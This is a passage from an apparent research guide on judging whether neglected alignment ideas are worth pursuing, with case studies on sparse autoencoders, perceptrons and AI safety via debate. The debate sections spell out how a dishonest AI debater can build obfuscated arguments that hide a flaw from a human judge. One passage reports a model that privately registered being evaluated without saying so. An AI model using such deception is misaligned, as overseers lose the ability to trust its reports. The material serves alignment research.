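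The outsiders they could identify already had posts at American medical schools or government grants. People who change discipline at the start of their careers seem to have a harder time. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people applying to do a PhD in a new discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. A recommendation from somebody who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of it. But those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptionally influential work, so some of the committees' caution may have been justified.

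### Papers that woke up late

A sleeping beauty is a paper that few people cite for years before it suddenly becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted to measure this without choosing an arbitrary length of sleep. They defined a beauty coefficient, B, which compares a paper's citations with a straight line from its publication year to the year in which its citations peaked. For each year, they take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations. They divide it by the actual number, or by 1 if there were no citations, and add up the results:

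B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for every year t from publication to the peak

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. The table shows the calculation for three invented papers that each peak at eight citations in their fourth year.

| Citations, years 0 to 4 | Line, years 0 to 4 | Amounts added | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 0 | 12 |
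| 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5, 8 | 0 + 0.75 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 0 | 4.5 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on adsorption that was rarely cited until 2002. Scores varied smoothly, with no natural cutoff between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers.

The late readers often came from another discipline. About 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field. For example, Wayne Zachary published a study of conflict in a small social group in 1977, and hardly anyone noticed it for about thirty years. Then network scientists began using his data to test methods for finding communities in networks.

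The main weakness of this measure as evidence of neglect is that a paper can be rarely cited while its idea is widely used. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a method for simplifying data with many variables, rose sharply only in 2002. Statisticians had been using the method for decades, often without citing Pearson. Citations to thirteen of the fifteen highest-scoring papers rose sharply between 1994 and 2007, perhaps partly because scientific publishing was growing rapidly.

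Very few little-cited papers later become widely cited. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) examined 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited in their first five years. Only 52 of them, or about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. Using a different definition, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no citations in their first five years. A paper's obscurity is therefore no reason to expect a revival.

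### Following the data

Scientists also favour questions for which they already have plenty of data, and AI tools may strengthen this tendency. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. The researchers used one language model to identify papers whose authors had used AI, and another model to map papers by content. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of the map than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests their authors paid less attention to one another's work.

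Individual scientists had good reason to use AI tools, since those who did published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Whether they used AI on a topic had little to do with how popular or well funded it already was, but a good deal to do with how much data was available. Hao and colleagues worry that scientists will neglect questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena first arose.

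The study compares two groups of papers, so it cannot show that AI caused the difference. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, too few to show that science as a whole had narrowed. Their similarity, as measured with a language model, may be higher simply because so many describe neural networks. Most of the evidence comes from older forms of machine learning, although early results for large language models were similar. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, the subjects closest to alignment research.

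### Why revived ideas cannot give the odds

All these studies suggest that scientists sometimes neglect good ideas, but none of them gives the odds that a particular quiet idea is good. People remember the neglected ideas that somebody revived and forget the rest. Suppose a field has 1,000 quiet ideas, and researchers later revive five, which become famous successes. Those five could be half of the good ideas, if there were ten, or 1% of them, if there were 500. Historians would have the same five stories either way, but a quiet idea chosen at random would have a 1% chance of being good in the first case and a 50% chance in the second.

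Sleeping beauties are by definition papers that were eventually recognized, and Ke and colleagues also left out almost 13 million papers that nobody had ever cited. Azoulay and colleagues could count the outsiders who entered a subfield and published, but not the ideas that outsiders tried there without success. The gene study has less of this survivorship bias because Stoeger and colleagues began with a list that included unstudied genes, but they could not say how many of those genes would be worth studying.

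These studies are more useful for estimating how often a good idea would have low activity. If a newcomer finds a specific reason for an idea's neglect, they should count low activity less heavily against it. Low activity should count in the idea's favor only if that reason keeps people away from good ideas more than from bad ones.

### Signs of neglect in alignment

If inertia is the cause, early papers may describe an obstacle that no longer exists, such as a missing dataset or too weak a model, yet few people have returned to the idea. The idea may also keep appearing as a comparison in other people's results tables without getting a paper of its own. Inertia is plausible in alignment because it is easiest to start from a model, benchmark and code that someone else has prepared. But the field is young and growing quickly, so its habits have had much less time to become fixed than those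 of genetics.

Career risk is a likely reason for low activity when a direction takes years to produce a first result, no conference suits its papers, and only people with secure jobs or independent funding stay in it. Foundational alignment research fits this description fairly well, partly because existing conferences serve it badly. Researchers at companies also have the incentives that Delaney and colleagues described.

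When disciplines are split, two sets of papers address the same problem in different words and rarely cite each other. A newcomer can look for a split by checking whether the best-known paper on each side is cited by anyone on the other. Such splits are probably common in alignment, since academics and safety researchers already use different names for some of the same work. An adviser in the other discipline would be especially useful for helping the newcomer find its literature and for vouching for them.

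A newcomer can look for a dominant group by adapting the measures that Azoulay and colleagues used: how many of a subfield's papers have the same person as an author, how often its members write with each other, and how many of their references stay inside the subfield. An empty direction has no such group, so the newcomer should look at the popular direction that competes with it for people. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) adds that researchers who share assumptions, methods and data are more likely to confirm each other's findings. Ten papers from one such group may therefore be much weaker evidence for its approach than they look. Alignment has only a few large employers and funders, so this kind of influence is plausible. Since the effect in the life sciences was modest, this influence probably explains small directions more often than empty ones.

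A shortage of data is easier to spot, because there is no dataset to train on and no accepted score to improve. It is a very plausible explanation for low activity in alignment directions that study failures nobody has yet observed, such as some forms of harm from many AI systems acting together. But a benchmark may also be missing because somebody tried to build one and couldn't define success, so a newcomer should look for abandoned attempts before treating its absence as an opportunity.

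## What abandonment leaves in the record

A team that tries an idea and drops it usually leaves some public traces, even if it never explains why. Its members stop publishing on the idea and start publishing on something else, and other researchers may mention a problem with the method in passing. A newcomer can look these up in a day or two. None of them proves much alone, since people also stop work because of money, illness or a new manager.

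Sparse autoencoders are an active research direction, but they are a good case to practise on because in March 2025 one of the main teams working on them announced that it was giving them lower priority and explained why. A newcomer can compare what the public signals suggest with what the team said.

### How sparse autoencoders work

While a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to tell from these what the model is representing, for example that a prompt is about France. Looking at one neuron at a time seemed hopeless, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

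A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern. Researchers train the SAE to reproduce x accurately while using few patterns at once, so nearly all f values are zero at any point in the text. They hope each pattern, called a latent, will match one concept a person can name.

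Nobody has a list of the concepts a model actually uses, so researchers can't check the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against one. Most researchers had judged SAEs by how well they reproduced the activations or by how readable the latents looked.

### What Google DeepMind tested

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) instead chose a practical test, detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some of these prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's refusals. The researchers expected a detector that used only a few readable concepts to ignore quirks of its training examples, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

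They compared it with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that computes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts given to a version of Google's Gemma 2 model, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. Some of the prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

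The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single SAE latent could not fit its training examples. With about twenty latents, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to do better. Extra training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

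In another experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. Performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information the probe needed.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Their latents had helped the team notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have relied on question marks. The team removed such differences before the comparison, and this helped the linear probe too.

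### Losing to a simpler tool

These results show that the SAEs of early 2025 did not beat a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, not that SAEs don't work. A probe can detect only what people have already labelled, whereas a researcher browsing an SAE's latents can notice something nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating mysterious failures.

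Smith and colleagues also could not say why the SAEs had performed worse, and wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. Or the model might use suitable concepts that these particular SAEs had failed to learn, which a better design could fix.

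How much the result should change a newcomer's mind depends on which claim they had believed. Suppose they thought there was a 30% chance that SAEs would transform interpretability. If SAEs would lose a test like this with probability 0.3 if that claim were true and 0.8 if it were false, the loss lowers the 30% to about 14%. Suppose they also thought there was a 70% chance that SAEs are useful for something. If SAEs would lose with probability 0.8 if that claim were true and 0.9 if it were false, the loss lowers the 70% only to about 67%.

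Smith and colleagues said that they would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour. Most of the clear successes were in niche or contrived settings. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find uses where they beat simpler tools. This argument from absence is fairly strong, because many capable people had been looking for such uses and had good reason to publish any they found.

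Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and reached a similar conclusion. Simple methods could also find flaws in a dataset, which had looked like a special strength of SAEs. The paper also reports that adding SAEs to a combination of standard methods brought no consistent gain. A forum post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, distinguishes the SAEs of the time from some future form that might be useful.

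### The shape of activity over time

A newcomer to a quiet direction can start by counting its papers per year, back to the earliest. If activity was never high, perhaps nobody seriously tried the idea, though a few people may have dismissed it in conversation before anyone wrote a paper. If activity rose and then fell, people did try it. Disappointing results may have made them stop, but they may also have lost a grant, finished the work or continued it under another name.

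The number of papers in a direction needs to be compared with the size of the field. If a direction's yearly output stays the same while the field grows by 20% a year, its share of the field's papers falls by nearly a third in two years.

Paper counts can also stay high long after opinion has changed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once had two main goals, scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science. Eight months after the team gave up those priorities, Arb Research still estimated that 50 to 100 full-time researchers were working on sparse coding, the heading that covers SAEs. It listed 44 outputs, compared with 33 for reverse engineering. But several of the 44 were critical, including the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, so it is worth reading at least the titles.

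### Whether anyone gave a reason

Researchers often announce that they have stopped working on a direction somewhere other than in a paper. Smith and colleagues did so in a forum post of results they did not think suitable for a paper. A search limited to journals and conferences would have missed it. Team blogs, progress reports and year-end reviews are better places to look.

The most useful reasons for abandoning a direction include a task, a comparison and a result, because somebody else can repeat the test. MIRI's phrase "largely failed" gave outsiders nothing to check. "Our priorities have changed" is even less informative, since people write it after successes as well as failures.

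A detailed reason for leaving a research direction may still have little to do with whether the idea is good. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks by splitting them into readable components. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Anthropic needed people to investigate misbehaviour by its models. It was also worried that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output.

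Those are reasons to do something else first, and they would apply even if the old programme had been going well. Lindsey also reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to get, while translating internal activity into text was showing more promise. That does count against the old programme, but less against SAEs, which can be useful even if nobody ever completes the account.

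### Where the leavers went

A newcomer can look up what each researcher behind the last few papers on an idea published over the next two years. If most of them stayed with the same problem but changed their method, they probably lost faith in the method. If they scattered to unrelated jobs, the cause was more likely personal or financial. This check can mislead when a group is small, because students graduate and staff follow their managers.

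The people who left SAEs knew them well. Seven of the eight people who wrote the DeepMind post had also written *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which introduced a better way to train SAEs. They had worked hard on the method and would have liked it to succeed, so their loss of confidence deserves more weight than a rival's criticism. They then turned to comparing models before and after further training, and to studying deceptive model organisms and models that reason at length. The team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that by December 2025 it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly practical problems.

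Subhash Kantamneni next worked on a tool that keeps the SAE's basic plan of compressing activations into a readable form and rebuilding them, but uses sentences instead of a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how one language model turns activations into a written description and another tries to recover the activations from it. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output.

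Arb Research had named nine people as examples of researchers in sparse coding, and four of them co-wrote the new paper. These four kept the goal and at least added another method. The nine are not a random sample, though, and researchers can work on a new tool without giving up the old one.

### Whether several teams stopped independently

Each exit by a team that had seen its own results adds evidence, as in Murto and Välimäki's model of departures. But exits that follow from the same result should together count as roughly one. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being good, and a team is half as likely to leave a good idea as a bad one (a likelihood ratio of 0.5). One exit lowers the chance to about 11%, and a second, independent exit lowers it to about 6%. If the second team left only because it had read the first team's report, the chance stays at about 11%.

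A newcomer can check whether two results are independent by comparing their author lists, funders, dates and data. Smith and colleagues cited Kantamneni and colleagues as a separate parallel project, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers. The datasets were different, so the second result still adds some evidence, though less than a result from an unconnected team would.

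Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provided more independent evidence in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They worked at different institutions and used a different kind of test, on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of those features. Galichin had earlier used SAEs to interpret reasoning in language models, so this criticism also came from someone who had worked with the method.

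Others kept working on SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but reported that even a short transcript could produce thousands to millions of latent activations to interpret, many of them about syntax. It therefore tested an SAE that works on the average of a whole turn in a conversation. An AI judge preferred this SAE's latents for describing a turn 77% of the time, but could use them to pick the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary SAE's latents.

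So one large team had stopped prioritizing SAEs while another was still improving them more than a year later, and both knew about the negative results. This looks more like a disagreement about which uses matter than a quiet consensus that the method is worthless.

### Whether later surveys still list it

Comparing successive editions of a survey takes only a few minutes. If an idea disappears, it may have failed, or the surveyors may have moved it under another heading, as happened with model organisms. An idea may also stay in the survey because nobody updated the entry. Arb Research deliberately tracks some things that did not work out, so a direction's presence on its list doesn't show that the direction is healthy.

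The 2025 entry for sparse coding listed five critiques, including the DeepMind post. Many recent outputs and several critiques suggest an active dispute. The introduction to a new paper can serve as a rough survey of the field in late 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) still lists SAEs among the foundations of most interpretability tools, along with linear directions (such as probes) and models that describe activations in words.

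### Where the criticism falls

Even when nobody has published a refutation, later authors may have criticised a method in a sentence or two while citing it. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl used language-processing software to find such sentences in immunology papers for *The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (2015). About one citation in forty was negative, so a paper with twenty citations would be expected to have one negative citation or none. A newcomer who finds none has therefore learned very little about whether other researchers doubted the method.

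A negative citation is not necessarily bad news. Negative citations tended to go to higher-quality papers, presumably because researchers don't bother to correct work that nobody uses. They mostly came from researchers close to the original authors in discipline and professional connections, who are best placed to spot a flaw. Papers that received them lost citations only slightly faster in the long run.

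It is more useful to sort the criticisms by the step of the method they concern. If several people independently object to the same step, the method probably gets stuck there, and a newcomer with no answer to the objection should expect to get stuck there too. Complaints about many different steps may mean that the method is weak throughout, or only that many people have used it.

Much of the criticism of SAEs concerns the step from reproducing activations to finding the model's own concepts. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that the reproduction itself was poor. When researchers replaced the real activations at one layer with an SAE's version, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability did not realise this, partly because of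 the scale on which papers reported the loss.

Reproducing the activations more closely would not be enough. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in their artificial data but missed most of the true features. Two of the critiques on Arb Research's list also challenge the step from reproducing activations to finding the model's concepts. According to their titles, SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and SAEs can "interpret" networks whose weights are random. A newcomer with another way to train SAEs should ask whether it gives any reason to expect that they will find the model's own concepts as well as copy its activations more closely.

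More recent critics question whether anyone needs SAEs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A preliminary audit of a 32-billion-parameter language model suggested that about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study that Cammarata also worked on, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

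If they are right, SAEs may be unnecessary for some purposes even where they work. The studies are also an example of researchers returning to a direction that much of the field had left. These researchers could work efficiently because earlier ones had published their objections to reading neurons directly, which let Shone and Dunlap test those objections one at a time.

### Whether the team closed for another reason

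Funders' announcements, news of layoffs and the fate of a team's other projects can show whether the work ended for reasons unrelated to the idea. If everything the team did stopped in the same month, the end of one project is weak evidence about the merit of its idea. But a funder may have withdrawn because the work was failing, and managers sometimes describe a failure as a reorganisation. It helps to check whether the team looked for money elsewhere and whether anyone else picked up the work.

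The Google DeepMind team could have continued with SAEs and chose not to. Closure can't explain the change, because the team went on publishing, and six of the eight people who wrote the March 2025 post also wrote the December 2025 account of the new strategy.

The table shows which way each finding should usually move a newcomer's estimates. Simply multiplying the effects together would be a mistake, because a single lost grant can stop a project's papers, scatter its staff and remove it from the next survey.

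| What the newcomer finds | Odds that people tried the idea and gave up | Odds that the idea is good |
|---|---|---|
| Activity was never high | Slightly down | Little change |
| Activity rose and then fell | Up | Down, unless money or a new name explains it |
| A team gave a specific reason based on its results | Up, almost to certainty for that team | Down for the use it tested, less for other uses |
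| A team said only that its priorities had changed | Up | Slightly down |
| Leavers took a new method to the same problem | Up | Down for the old method |
| Leavers scattered to unrelated work | Little change | Little change |
| Several teams stopped, each because of its own results | Up a lot | Down a lot |
| Several teams stopped because of one shared result | Up | Down about as much as for one team |
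| Later surveys dropped the idea | Slightly up | Slightly down |
| Later surveys list recent work that uses the idea | Down | Slightly up |
| Independent critics object to the same step | Up | Down, until someone fixes or avoids that step |
| No critical citations | Little change | Little change |
| The whole team closed for lack of money | Back toward the estimate before the work stopped | Back toward the estimate before the work stopped |

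## Whether the old objection still holds

A team may have had a good reason for abandoning a research direction and explained it clearly, but that reason may no longer apply. Usually nobody goes back to check, because the people who left are busy with other work and newcomers often know only that the idea failed.

### Four kinds of objection

A proof of impossibility rules out every version of an idea. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing proved that no computer program can determine for every program whether that program will eventually stop. An objection based on such a proof fails only if the proof contains a mistake or one of its assumptions doesn't fit the problem. An argument that depends on an unproved conjecture is less secure, and researchers refuted several well-known conjectures in 2026.

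Other proofs cover only one version of an idea, such as one network design, so a different design may avoid the problem even though the proof is correct. A newcomer needs to find out which feature of the design the proof depends on, and whether a version without that feature could still work.

Some objections are that a research direction lacks a resource it needs, such as models that show enough power-seeking to study, rather than that the idea itself is flawed. These objections are the easiest to check because they no longer apply once the resource exists.

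Researchers may also judge that an idea isn't useful enough. They may think that it will take too long, that a simpler tool does better, or that the theory is too far from how developers train real systems. Someone might make the last objection to assistance games, which model an AI helping a person whose goals it has to infer. A new use, a better result or the failure of the simpler tool can overturn such a judgement, but people may reasonably disagree about whether it has.

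When an objection no longer holds, the newcomer's estimate should return to what it was before the objection, and no higher. Suppose a failed attempt had lowered it from 20% to 11%. If it turns out that the computers of the time were too slow for even a good idea to work, the failure is not evidence against the idea, and the estimate should return to 20%.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known case concerns neural networks. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learns to sort inputs into two classes. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold, t. After each mistake it adjusts the weights, w₁ and w₂, and the threshold.

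Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematically trained AI researchers, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The simplest example of the limits they studied is "exclusive or", where the answer should be "yes" when exactly one of the inputs is 1 and the other is 0. A perceptron that got this right would have to meet three conditions:

- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the answer is "no", so t is at least 0.
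- With one input at 1, the answer is "yes", so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t.
- With both inputs at 1, the answer is "no", so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

By the second condition, w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t, which contradicts the third condition. No weights meet all three conditions, so training can't find them.

The book's main theorems cover larger perceptrons, which have a layer of fixed detectors in front of the adjustable weights. Each detector is connected to some of the points in an image. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine cannot determine whether the number of dark points is odd unless at least one detector is connected to all the points. To determine whether a shape is in one piece, the detectors must be connected to more points as the image grows.

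All this is still true, but it applies to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with another layer can easily compute "exclusive or". One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on if only the first of them is on. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do more. They suspected that adding them would be "sterile", but they presented this as an intuition and called for research to confirm or reject it.

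Many readers took the book as a judgment against neural networks in general. In his 1996 history of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the proofs were more open to interpretation. In his account, people came to read them as a reason to abandon neural networks because a rival approach, programming computers to manipulate symbols, was becoming established and gaining control of funding and authority. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, researchers rewrote the history and stressed how narrow the proofs had been.

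### What changed for neural networks

Researchers lacked a good way to train several layers. A perceptron's unit is either on or off, so a tiny change to an early weight usually has no effect on the answer, which leaves no way to tell which direction to move the weight. If the units have smooth outputs, a tiny change has a measurable effect. Backpropagation calculates that effect for every weight by working backward from the error at the output, one layer at a time. Several people had found versions of it earlier, but it became widely known only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986.

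Even then, large networks were too slow to train on ordinary processors. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, uses this delay as a main example in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argues that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time, and graphics chips, developed largely for video games, turned out to be good at this. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google experiment used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, while one a year later did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

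The rejection of neural networks rested on three objections. The proof about single-layer networks still holds. The judgement that more layers would lead nowhere was wrong, and the lack of fast hardware was a real obstacle for decades. Someone who saw in 1970 that the proof didn't cover deeper networks would have been right, but would still have had to wait a long time for good results. A newcomer who finds that one objection no longer holds should therefore check for others.

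### The 2018 debate proposal

Researchers have worked on one objection to AI safety via debate in unusual detail. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Developers train two AI debaters to win a human judge's verdict, in the hope that telling the truth will be the best strategy, because an honest opponent can always expose a lie.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to some software and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The AI that wrote the change traces through the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library. Their disagreement comes down to which version of the library is in use, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of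 the code.

Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. If each claim rests on ten subclaims and the argument goes six levels deep, there are a million basic claims. The judge needs to check only one of them, provided that the honest debater leads the judge to a false one.

The 2018 paper included a theorem that a judge who can do only short calculations can, by watching a debate, settle any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer took. But the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw.

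### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to prevent several kinds of cheating. For example, dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant, so the new rules allowed questions to a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement. But they could not fix what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither debater knows where it is.

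Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows it isn't prime, but nobody has published a quick way to find the factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into a thousand ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one it is.

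Here the trick is fairly obvious, and Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. Their more worrying example is a method of arguing for any false claim, F. The dishonest debater picks another claim, A, with an even chance of being true, and argues for F in two steps, "A is true" and "A implies F". In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two steps is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

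The dishonest debater then defends each step in the same way, using two more uncertain claims, B and C. This gives four steps:

| Step | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| (B implies A) implies A | A is false and B is false |
| C implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 steps and still only one is false. A judge who checks one step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

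The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest argument may also have a thousand steps that all need to be true. A dishonest opponent can claim, as the honest debater did before, that there must be a mistake somewhere. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will be correct. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying.

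They concluded that debate might work only for arguments that are small compared with the computing available in training, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions have no such argument behind them. A reader later asked under the post whether this was the main reason interest had fallen in amplification, a related method that also breaks questions into parts.

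### Two attempts to get round it

Irving and others first dealt with the problem by giving up the splitting. In their "doubly-efficient" debate, one AI writes out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, explains that the honest AI needs little more computing than solving the task itself would take. But a model may have learned shortcuts that give it an answer quickly, while an argument that a human could follow would be far too long to write out.

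The same post describes a way to test whether a debater knows what it claims to know. In the prime-number example, the honest debater could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of its opponent about the factors of the result. If the copy denies that there is a factor in a range that contains one, it doesn't have the knowledge it claims. This test works only for problems where someone can easily create a disguised example with a known answer. For some problems based on cryptographic functions, creating such an example is as hard as solving the problem.

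### How prover-estimator debate works

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI, Alice, tries to prove her answer. The other, Bob, only estimates probabilities. In the corrected version published in 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
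2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. If these estimates imply a different probability for the main claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains when the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses when it is in the other.
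4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim directly.

Bob's gains and losses are the opposite of Alice's in these comparisons, and the stakes rise from round to round.

Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one for the human to judge and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. She would do no better by saying that 90% is too high, so the obfuscated argument gains her nothing on average, even though Bob hasn't found the flaw.

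The difficulty comes when Alice is honest. Suppose she knows that all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can say that the main claim is certainly false and still give each subclaim a 90% probability, as he would if exactly one were false. Alice correctly says that 90% is too low, but she gains only 0.1 because Bob's lie about each subclaim is small, even though his lie about the main claim is very large.

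The protocol therefore needs Alice's argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly wrong. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. The protocol fixes ρ in advance and multiplies the stakes by ρ in every round, so that catching Bob's small lie later makes up for missing his large lie earlier.

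### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does, if she has a stable enough argument and can answer all its subclaims. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 80% of the time, that Bob can hold her to about 80% of the honest reward, so she does best by telling the truth. If she has no stable argument, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it still doesn't reward false answers on average.

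The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof limits how much more computing Bob needs than Alice, but the limit contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also uses the correct answers to construct Bob, and nobody would have those in a real debate. It shows that a good enough Bob exists but leaves open whether training would find him.

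The main theorem as first published also contained a mistake. Its definition of stability used the probability that each subclaim is true given the ones before it. The corrected definition limits the probability that each subclaim, taken on its own, is wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they co-wrote the July 2026 version. For about a year, anyone who relied on the proof was relying on a faulty one, so a rebuttal needs checking as much as the objection does.

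### Barnes's reply

Elizabeth Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work impressed her. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. It had always been possible to avoid rewarding obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one, but the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look the same. She thought the new protocol did not solve the examples in the original report, because stability rules out any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step.

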